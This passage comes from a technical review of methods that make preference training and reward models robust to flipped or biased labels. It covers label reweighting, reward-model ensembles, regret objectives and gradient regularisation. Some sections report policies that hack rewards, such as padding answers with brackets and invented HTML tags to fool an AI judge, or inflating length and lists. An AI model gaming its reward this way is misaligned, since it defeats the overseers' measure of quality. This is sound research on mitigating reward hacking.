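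DPO-PRO has an advantage at a noise level of 0.6 because it learns nothing from the reversed labels. Noise at that level reverses every preference, so a true preference of 90 per cent becomes 42 per cent. All soft labels then lie between 40 and 60 per cent, and with ρ = 0.1 the loss is lowest when the policy does not change. This is a sensible response to reversed labels, but it does not show that the method can recover the true preferences.

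On a second task, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. Without noise, DPO won 55.0 per cent of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0 per cent and DPO-PRO 35.3 per cent. At a noise level of 0.3, the order reversed, with DPO-PRO at 63.9 per cent, Dr. DPO at 54.8 per cent and DPO at 45.0 per cent. Robustness to noise could explain a smaller drop in win rate, but not why DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled, so these figures probably contain a lot of random variation.

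### Deciding whether a label is correct, reversed or uninformative

Some methods estimate what happened to each label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give every annotator a reliability η, the probability that one of their labels is correct. The estimated probability that a particular label is correct is then

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

If an annotator's estimated reliability η is 0.8 and the model gives their label a probability of 10 per cent, the probability w that the label is correct is 31 per cent. RE-PO trains the policy towards w instead of 100 per cent, then updates η to the average w of the annotator's labels. The method can use DPO, IPO or other preference losses.

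Cao and colleagues describe a low w as flipping the direction of training. With DPO's loss, however, the weight on the recorded label is w − p, which is positive whenever η is above one half. Training then still pushes towards the recorded winner, but less strongly. In the example, the weight is 0.21, compared with 0.90 under standard DPO. Forward correction with a flip rate of 1 − η gives the same push, so RE-PO's contribution is a way to estimate that rate for each annotator.

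RE-PO's reliability estimates provably converge to the true values if the model already predicts the true preferences perfectly, which is the goal of training. RE-PO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B by up to seven percentage points.

PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, can reverse the direction of training. It compares each pair's margin with a running average and divides the difference by a running standard deviation to get a score z. Before adding constants for each case and converting to weights that sum to one, it scores three possibilities:

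- the label is correct: z/τ₁
- the label is reversed: −z/τ₁
- the pair is uninformative: −|z|/τ₂

The temperatures τ₁ and τ₂ control how sharply the weights respond to z. The first case uses DPO's loss, the second uses the same loss with the responses swapped, and the third uses a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO, and later corrections are strongest where one case clearly dominates.

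Because z is relative to the average, a pair can look reversed when its margin is positive but smaller than usual. In a test, the reversed case received 27 per cent of the total weight when 5 per cent of labels were flipped, and 47 per cent when 30 per cent were flipped. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights are not probabilities.

They compared several methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B with uniformly flipped UltraFeedback labels. A reward model judged the responses against those of a DPO model trained without flips:

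| Labels flipped | Dr. DPO | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 47% | 56% | 67% |
| 10% | 46% | 48% | 55% | 66% |
| 20% | 43% | 41% | 65% | 71% |
| 30% | 34% | 39% | 57% | 62% |

The test used the Vicuna set of 80 questions, so each figure has a sampling error of about five points. Vicuna was also PLC-DPO's best benchmark without added label flips, so PLC-DPO's lead here is probably larger than usual.

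Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5 per cent of comparisons against a DPO model trained on the same data. Dr. DPO won 50.3 per cent, RE-PO 49.2 per cent and ROPO 46.7 per cent. ROPO averaged 59.6 per cent on UltraFeedback but fell as low as 12.7 per cent on other datasets. Each method used one fixed recipe throughout, and ROPO's apparently did not transfer.

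Reversing labels seems to matter more than discounting them. On four of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 59.0 per cent with Qwen2.5-1.5B. That average fell to 51.6 per cent without the reversed case, but only to 57.6 per cent without the uninformative one. On MultiPref, the method gave "uninformative" an average weight of 8 per cent on pairs where annotators agreed, and only 10 per cent on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

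### Learned weights for pairs and tokens

Qu and colleagues use a small neural network to set the weight of each pair. Its inputs are the margin and the sum of the two implied rewards. To train it without clean labels, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, then adjust the network so that the policy makes the same choice for the original and the back-translated prompt. They use only pairs on which the policy's confidence is at least 60 per cent.

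They tested this on Llama-2-7B with uniform flips, and GPT-5.1 compared the responses with those of ordinary DPO trained on the same noisy data. The table gives the share of 800 comparisons that each method won. Ties count separately, so a share below 50 per cent can still mean more wins than losses:

| Method | Summaries: 20% flips | 30% | 40% | Dialogue: 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
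| Dr. DPO | 55.4% | 60.9% | 49.6% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 39.9% |
| Fixed weight p | 55.0% | 61.5% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 63.9% | 37.5% |
| Learned weights | 61.6% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| Learned weights, trained on clean labels | 52.8% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 73.4% | 39.0% |

Multiplying DPO's weight by p gives the same relative weights as Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, which may explain why the first two rows are so similar. Learned weights did clearly better in some settings but not in others. With 40 per cent of the dialogue labels flipped, the network gave unflipped and flipped pairs nearly the same average weight, 0.52 and 0.50. Training the network on clean labels did not improve the result in that setting.

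Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, weight individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Their reason is that a bad response may contain many harmless words. PORT ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a batch and gives position t in a pair the weight

1.5 × exp(−0.3 × (F_rejected − F_chosen))

where each F is the share of tokens in the batch that have a lower probability. A position gets less weight when the model finds the rejected token much more likely than the chosen one.

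The discount is mild, because these settings keep every weight between 1.11 and 2.02, so no position counts for less than it does in ordinary DPO. On average, the weights have about the same effect as multiplying β by 1.5, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the differences between tokens. PORT also matches tokens by position, although the tenth tokens of two responses may be unrelated.

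On LLaMA2-7B, with 30 per cent of the AlpacaFarm labels flipped, PORT reached a gold reward of 3.82, compared with 3.39 for Dr. DPO and 2.66 for DPO. In a test with 40 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data flipped uniformly, 53 per cent of PORT's responses were safe, compared with 48 per cent for Dr. DPO and 38 per cent for DPO. When the same share of labels was flipped but the errors fell mostly on close pairs, the figures were 49, 44 and 38 per cent.

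### When the suspect label is correct

Any method that relies on the model's judgement can mistake a hard but correct label for a wrong one. Suppose the model ranks 10 per cent of pairs the wrong way, and labels are flipped independently of its mistakes. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped, the model disagrees with 26 per cent of all labels, and about a third of those are correct. If 5 per cent are flipped, it disagrees with 14 per cent, and about two thirds of those are correct. The flip rate must be higher than the model's error rate for most of the rejected labels to be wrong. Otherwise, discounting them mainly reduces the weight of correct labels from which the model could learn most.

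Zhu and colleagues derive a similar condition for PORT. Under uniform flips, a flip rate above the average probability the model gives to the wrong response is sufficient for reweighting to help. That probability is one half at the start of training, when discounting a pair removes more correct signal than noise. They also predict no benefit if the errors are exactly the randomness already built into the Bradley–Terry model.

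Even the better detectors make many mistakes. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, PLC-DPO ranked a random flipped pair as more suspicious than a random unflipped one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Systematic bias causes the opposite problem, because a wrong label that follows a consistent pattern looks plausible. The last column of the table below returns to the hurried judges who favour long answers. With many labels on a pair, the losses settle at these preferences for the better response:

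| Loss | True 90%, clean labels | True 90%, 30% flips | True 60%, 30% flips | True 60%, biased judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90% | 66% | 54% | 40% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 99% | 79% | 58% | 31% |
| ROPO loss, α = 14 | 99% | 93% | 75% | 12% |
| R3M, λ = 0.2 | 98% | 90% | 83% | 13% |
| Symmetric loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1, soft labels | 81% | 51% | 50% | 50% |

ROPO and R3M strengthen whichever side has the majority, which nearly restores the 90 per cent preference after uniform label flips. When the majority is biased, they treat the correct labels as outliers and make the bias worse. DPO-PRO avoids this only because it learns almost nothing from weak preferences, including correct ones.

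Estimating each annotator's reliability does not correct a bias that most annotators share. If most of them prefer long answers, the model learns to prefer long answers too, and RE-PO then rates a careful annotator who picks short ones as unreliable. Qu and colleagues' consistency test also misses this bias, because a policy that always prefers the longer response will make the same choice after the prompt is translated. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that PLC-DPO's evidence can be wrong when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors. Detecting such errors requires information from outside the training labels, such as a small set of careful judgements by people who do not share the bias.

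## Reward ensembles and other conservative objectives

KL and chi-squared penalties limit how far a policy can move towards a high reward. A conservative objective instead lowers the reward where it may be unreliable. The usual way to find these places is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where their scores differ.

### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning several scores into one reward:

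- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score any model gives
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models score two responses, one sound and one wrong. The fifth model badly overrates the wrong response, perhaps because it memorised a flipped label on a similar pair:

| Response | Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
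|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Wrong | 0, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 5.9 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.57 |

If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and β is 1, a policy trained on the fifth model alone gives the wrong response 99 per cent of the time. Using the mean reduces this to 55 per cent, the minimum to 27 per cent and the variance penalty to 7 per cent. With the mean, a larger β would again only move the probability of the wrong response closer to 50 per cent.

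Conservative objectives can also rank a good response too low. Suppose four models give a third response a score of 2 and one gives it 0. Its mean is 1.6 and its score after the variance penalty is 1.28, so both rules rank it first. Its minimum is 0, so taking the minimum ranks it below the merely sound response.

Taking the minimum reward or penalising variance only makes sense if the models share a zero point. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on differences between rewards, so a model can add any constant to all its rewards for a prompt without changing the loss. This doesn't affect how the mean ranks responses, but the minimum may then come from the same model every time, and the offset counts as disagreement in the variance penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in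 each pair towards zero.

### Ensembles trained on flipped labels

Coste and colleagues used a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters as the policy. It wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a reward model with seven billion parameters, trained on human preferences, served as the gold reward and labelled the pairs. The team then flipped the labels on 25 per cent of the pairs, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. The five reward models in each ensemble were trained on identical data, including the flipped labels. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

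The main results come from reward models with 44 million parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the highest-scoring one is used. With clean labels and n = 12,500, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30 per cent higher than the average for single reward models. With flipped labels, it was up to about 75 per cent higher, though the paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70 per cent. Using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation with flipped labels, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

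A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where the score's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. In best-of-n sampling with flipped labels, all three rules beat single reward models in about 58 per cent of comparisons, and the mean was within a percentage point of the other two. By this measure, most of the benefit came from averaging rather than caution. Caution made more difference with PPO, where the variance penalty won 59 to 63 per cent of comparisons across three sizes of reward model, while the mean won 51 per cent with the smallest and 56 per cent with the largest.

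Although all five models had seen the same flipped labels, the variance between them at the start of PPO training was much higher than with clean labels, presumably because each model had fitted the noise differently. This variance grew to about two and a half times its initial level when the policy trained on the mean reward, but rose by only about 20 per cent with the variance penalty. A policy evidently drifts towards responses on which the models disagree unless the reward discourages it.

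Picking the best single reward model would not have been a reliable substitute for an ensemble. In one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did. Results changed little between four and five models, and the pattern held with 35 per cent of labels flipped. The main drawback is that every response needs four or five scores. A developer can avoid this by averaging the models' weights into one network.

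The sample answers give an idea of what improved. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a more varied answer, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is less than 20 miles south.

### What this means for the KL penalty

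Coste and colleagues also varied the KL weight β in PPO with 25 per cent of the labels flipped. With a single reward model, the gold reward stopped declining during training only when β reached 0.2, and the final score at that weight was much lower. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance.

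With a single reward model, the final score was highest at β = 0.01, even though the gold reward still declined somewhat. A penalty strong enough to stop the decline gave a lower final score. Of the weights the team tried, 0.01 was also the best for a single model with clean labels, so flipping a quarter of the labels did not make a stronger penalty worthwhile. The ensemble mean was an exception, as its best weight rose from 0.01 to 0.1 when the labels were flipped.

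Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar pattern with human labels. They used PPO to train a dialogue model on T5 reward models of different sizes, and a larger T5 reward model with 11 billion parameters scored the results. The ensembles below use the mean of five models:

| KL weight β | 220M parameters, single | 220M, ensemble | 3B parameters, single | 3B, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | not tested | not tested | 2.25 | 2.65 |
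| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.55 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

At β = 0.3, the ensemble made almost no difference because the policy barely changed. With the small reward models, the best β was 0.1 for a single model and 0.05 for the ensemble, which also reached a higher score. A better reward thus allowed a weaker penalty. Setting β too low also did far less harm with the ensemble than with a single small model.

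*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the two methods work well together. It gives a formula for how much true reward a policy loses by training on a flawed reward, and the error enters that formula only as exp(error/β). Halving the error has the same effect on this factor as doubling β, but doubling β also halves the influence of the true reward.

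For example, suppose the true reward favours the better of two responses by 1 point, but the error favours the worse one by 1.5. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, the better response gets 38 per cent at β = 1. Doubling β raises this to 44 per cent, which still leaves the worse response more likely, while halving the error raises it to 56 per cent.

### Errors that every model shares

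Ensembles catch an error only if some of the models do not make it. Suppose the five models agree on a response except that some of them overrate it by the same amount. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty limits the excess reward to 0.125 points if one model makes the error and to 2 points if four do. If all five make it, the variance is zero, so the penalty sets no limit, and taking the minimum of the five scores doesn't help either.

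Models trained on the same labels are likely to share errors. In the earlier example with many labels on each pair, flipping 30 per cent of the labels reduced the fitted margin from 2.20 to 0.66. Every model in an ensemble would learn the same reduced margin, so a conservative rule would have no disagreement to act on. Likewise, if hurried judges favour long answers, all five models learn to favour them.

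Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra models. If the errors of J models have an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble's mean is only as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 2.

They also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If all the models give high scores to lists, either lists really are better or every model overrates them, and the scores would be the same either way. As with biased labels, telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a compatible result for policies. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel, but the policy approaches the one that training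 on the shared bias would produce.

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors in practice. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times on the same labels. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ones whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like Coste and colleagues'.

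The 25 reward models for each task and size usually differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Standard accuracy tests therefore miss large differences in how reward models behave when a policy is optimised for high scores. In best-of-64 sampling on the summarisation task, responses chosen using a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time on average. Averaging the scores from five fine-tuning runs raised this to 87.3 per cent, and combining five pretraining runs raised it to 90 per cent.

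Even when the reward models in an ensemble had different pretraining, they shared flaws that the policy exploited. About 8 per cent of the responses in the dialogue data contained lists, but after PPO training on the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

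Some of these patterns came from the labels. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly amplified that preference. The labels don't explain the lists as well, because lists were about as common in rejected responses as in preferred ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way when the policy moves far from the training data. If so, a small KL penalty may help an ensemble by keeping the policy close enough to that data for disagreement between the models to indicate unreliable rewards.

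The choice of evaluator also affects how serious overoptimisation appears. The 11-billion-parameter T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, showed more overoptimisation.

Eisenstein and colleagues describe their conclusions as more negative than those of Coste and colleagues, but the results are compatible. Both teams found that ensembles beat single reward models. Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model both to label the data and to score the results, and they added the labelling errors artificially. Their labels therefore lacked the consistent biases of human annotators, which an ensemble cannot detect.

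Later work has found shared errors among AI judges too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training on GSM8K maths problems with language models' evaluations as the reward. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

Training each reward model on different annotators' labels would make random mistakes more independent across the ensemble. Coste and colleagues did not split their data because reward models trained on less data perform worse.

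### Regret instead of worst-case reward

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Wasserstein distributionally robust regret optimisation, a conservative objective that needs only one reward model. It assumes that the true rewards may differ from the learned ones by a limited amount. The Wasserstein distance measures how far values must shift, on average, to turn one distribution into another. For a single prompt, the budget δ limits the total difference between the true and learned rewards, summed over all responses.

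Standard robust optimisation chooses the policy with the highest reward in the worst case. Wang and colleagues consider this too cautious because it judges a policy in isolation. They instead minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same true rewards. If every response to a prompt is poor, the policy's reward is low but its regret may be small, since no other policy would have done much better.

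Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and δ is 2. The paper's formulas give these policies:

| Objective | Probabilities of the three responses | Average learned reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest learned reward | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Best worst-case reward | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

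The worst-case objective splits the probability equally between the top two responses, as if their learned rewards were the same. The regret objective also spreads the probability, but gives more to the first response. At δ = 10, the worst-case policy gives each of the three responses a third, while the regret policy gives them 43, 33 and 23 per cent.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case policy. Always choosing the top-ranked response would then do better than either. Uniform flips preserve the ranking when each pair has many labels, so neither form of hedging would improve the average true reward. Hedging helps when the learned reward may rank the wrong response first.

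The practical version builds on GRPO. It samples 16 responses per prompt from the policy and adds a bonus to the learned reward, mainly for high-scoring responses that the policy seldom produces. This keeps the policy from concentrating on a single response that appears best. The budget δ grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference because the reward model is expected to become less reliable further away. The method therefore uses KL to set how much to distrust the reward, rather than as a penalty.

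Wang and colleagues compared methods in the same setting as the GRPO run without a KL penalty described earlier. The table gives the highest gain in the separate evaluation model's score during training, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak gain | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 36 |
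| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

The regret method gained 13 per cent more than GRPO at its peak, and the worst-case objective did worse than using the learned reward unchanged. A simpler version of the regret method, which gives the whole bonus to one response, reached only 1.17. The gain therefore depends on implementation details as well as the choice of regret.

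Wang and colleagues' experiments are a weak test of ensembles. The five ensemble members were small models such as DistilBERT and MiniLM, whereas PPO, GRPO and the regret method used a different reward model based on DeBERTa. The ensemble runs also omitted the small KL penalty that Coste and colleagues found necessary to prevent overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues tuned the regret method over a grid of settings but report no similar search for the ensembles.

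A developer would need a trustworthy evaluator to find the peak, as with choosing β. The team used a stronger reward model to find it and to set the initial budget.

They repeated the comparison with a weaker and a stronger reward model, which agreed with the evaluation model on 73.6 and 95.2 per cent of pairs respectively, compared with 85.7 per cent for the reward model in the main test. The methods performed much more alike with the strongest reward model, which made few errors. With the weakest, overoptimisation was more severe and the methods differed more. None of these tests used flipped labels, so they show how the method performs when the reward model makes errors in general, but not whether it helps when wrong labels cause those errors.

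## Regularising how the network is trained

Unlike conservative objectives, some regularisers do not change the rewards but act on the network's gradients, internal features or weights during training. A penalty on the policy's gradient worked better than a KL penalty in tests with weak reward models, but those tests did not include flipped labels. Two methods for training the reward model have done well with a quarter of the labels flipped.

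### Why a flat solution might be more accurate

The gradient describes how the average reward would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly, and its norm measures how steep that change is. The gradient is zero at the top of a peak, but training never stays exactly there because each step uses a random sample of responses. If the reward falls by ½hd² at a distance d from the top, the slope there is hd. A peak ten times as sharp (h ten times as large) therefore has a squared gradient norm 100 times as large at the same distance, so penalising the squared norm favours flat peaks.

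Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this idea to replace the KL penalty. Their policy maximises

average reward − γ × (gradient norm)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in this objective keeps the policy near the reference. The team argues that policies often exploit sharp peaks in the learned reward. For example, odd formatting may lead a judge to give a wrong answer a high score, while nearly identical answers score poorly.

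Their theoretical argument links such peaks to errors in the reward model. On a flat peak, small changes to the parameters, and so to the responses, make little difference to the learned reward. On a sharp peak, two nearly identical responses can get very different rewards. If true quality changes only gradually from one response to the next, the reward model must be wrong about such a pair. Let P be the probability that two responses sampled from the policy form such a pair, K the smallest gap between their learned rewards and T the largest possible gap between their true rewards. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

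2 × (σ(K) − σ(T))² × P

With K = 3 and T = 0.1, this is 0.37 × P, so the excess loss is at least 0.037 if such pairs make up 10 per cent of the policy's output, and at least 0.0037 if they make up 1 per cent.

The argument has large gaps when applied to language. It assumes that the policy chooses continuous actions with normally distributed noise, like a robot setting the angle of a joint, whereas text consists of separate tokens. It also needs a measure of distance between responses, but true quality does not change gradually, since changing one digit can make a correct maths answer wrong. Most importantly, the theorem shows that sharp peaks imply errors but does not show that flat ones are correct. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that their penalty could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. They also changed "prevents" in the title of the first version,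 from February 2026, to "mitigates" in the conference version.

Because of these limits, the penalty should help with some flipped labels more than others. A reward model that memorises a wrong label may give one bad response a high score and similar responses low ones, and the penalty should discourage this kind of error. When each pair has many labels, uniform flips shrink the margins, which makes the reward flatter but no more accurate. Hurried judges who favour long answers may produce a reward that rises steadily with length, so the error has no sharp peak for the penalty to discourage.

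### Estimating the penalty with a second gradient

To penalise the gradient norm, training needs to know how the gradient itself changes as the parameters change. A full table of these second derivatives for a model with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries. Ackermann and colleagues instead use an existing shortcut, called a finite-difference estimate:

1. Sample responses, score them and compute the gradient g of the training loss.
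2. Move the parameters by ε × g, a tiny step that makes the loss worse. The team used ε = 0.001.
3. Compute the gradient g′ at the new position, using the same responses.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them with g + (γ/ε)(g′ − g).

If γ equals ε, the last formula reduces to g′, so the policy follows the gradient from the slightly worse position. This is close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older method for finding flat solutions. The maths experiments set γ equal to ε. For a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, γ was 0.03, which adds 30 times the difference between the two gradients.

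Strictly, the policy should generate new responses after the parameters change. Reusing the old ones saves most of the time, because generating responses in one maths experiment took 7.4 seconds on average, while the update took 0.06 seconds without the penalty and 0.15 seconds with it. Reuse also did better than resampling in a small test, with 58.4 against 53.0 per cent at the best settings, but each setting was run only once.

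### Reference resets

A less direct way to reach flat solutions is to replace the reference policy periodically. The policy trains with a KL penalty for a fixed number of steps, usually 200 in these experiments, and then becomes the new reference. ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs, introduced these resets to stop the KL term from outweighing the reward.

Resets loosen the overall constraint. If every round reaches its best policy, each one multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(reward/β). After k rounds, the result is the best policy for a single round with the weaker penalty β/k, so five rounds at β = 0.3 match one round at β = 0.06. In a test of these two settings, the learned rewards were similar after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Both settings have the same end point in theory, so the difference must come from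 the path that training takes.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to flatness. In a run with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient norm jumped after each reset and fell once the reward had levelled off. The policy's sharpness and the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own responses fell at the same time. This loss is an imperfect measure of accuracy because it also depends on how much the two responses in each pair differ.

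Resets may also help because each new reference holds the policy near a good region that the previous round found. The team suggests this to explain why lowering β in stages with the original reference worked better than a fixed β but not as well as resets. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues) points out that RLHF usually keeps the policy close to both the initial policy, through a KL penalty, and the current policy, through limits on each update. Resets bring these two reference points closer together.

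The team tested resets on TL;DR summaries, with an eight-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward for both labelling and judging. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | GRPO with KL | GRPO with KL and resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
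| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four cases, and no fixed β matched them for the smaller Pythia model. They made little difference to DPO, perhaps because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit. That explanation may be incomplete, since *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) improves DPO with a method that seeks flat solutions.

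### Gradient regularisation against a KL penalty

The main comparison used Qwen2.5 models and AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preference pairs and later judged the trained models against reference responses. The team looked for the best strength of each regulariser at each model size, although they tried only one strength of gradient regularisation for the largest model:

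| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every model size. It beat the KL penalty by less than two points for the two smaller models and by more than six for the largest.

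For the 1.5B model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times, with a new starting policy and reward model each time. The middle column below is the run shown above:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3, strongest reward model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| KL penalty with resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |

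Resets beat gradient regularisation by about two points with the strongest reward model, but trailed it by six and two points with the weaker ones. The team takes this as evidence that gradient regularisation is more robust to a poor reward model. The comparison with the plain KL penalty supports this less clearly, because gradient regularisation led the penalty by 3.2 and 1.6 points with the weaker reward models and by 1.7 with the strongest. The quality of the reward model and starting policy mattered much more than the choice of regulariser.

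None of this tests robustness to wrong labels. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, so any consistent bias it has would be treated as correct. The reward models were weak because they were small and had limited data, not because anyone had corrupted their labels.

The largest gains came when an AI judge supplied the reward directly. The team trained models on the GSM8K word problems, using either a program that checked the answer or a Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters. They did not tune the penalty strengths for this task. These are the shares of test problems solved:

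| Reward | Model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The judge was given the correct answer, but a policy trained without a penalty still got undeserved reward from it by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty helped with this judge, but it made results worse or had no effect with the reliable program. Gradient regularisation helped with both.

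### Flatness in other experiments

Two other groups have studied related methods, neither with noisy preference labels. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) added SAM to GRPO and two of its variants for maths problems with program-checked answers. The models became more likely to find at least one correct answer in 256 attempts and were no less accurate on a single attempt. This supports flatness as a way to keep a policy diverse, which was the paper's aim, but does not test its effect on reward errors. The two groups' theories are related, because Ackermann and colleagues' proof extends earlier work by Lee and Yoon.

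Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, studied reward errors in image generation. While training Stable Diffusion 1.5, they tracked the reward model's sharpness, which is how far its score fell after the most damaging small change to an image. Greater sharpness was correlated with lower scores from two other preference models (−0.80 and −0.67). Training on the lowest reward among slightly altered images reduced reward hacking. Altering the generator's parameters in the same way also reduced it, and combining the two methods worked best.

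Images suit the theory better than text because a small change to an image is easy to define. However, the correlations were measured during training, so sharpness and overoptimisation may have increased together without one causing the other.

### Keeping a reward model's language features

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a new layer that outputs a score. The new layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort the hidden states, the internal features that the model learned from large amounts of text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep both layers and train them together on

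(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

The simplest text-generation loss trains the model to reproduce the chosen response. It is derived from a game against an adversarial policy, similar to the one behind Liu and colleagues' supervised loss for DPO. But this loss regularises the reward model, and the policy is trained separately.

With 40,000 training labels and a Gemma model with two billion parameters, the reward models picked the recorded winner this often:

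| Training method | Same source as the training data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| With text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

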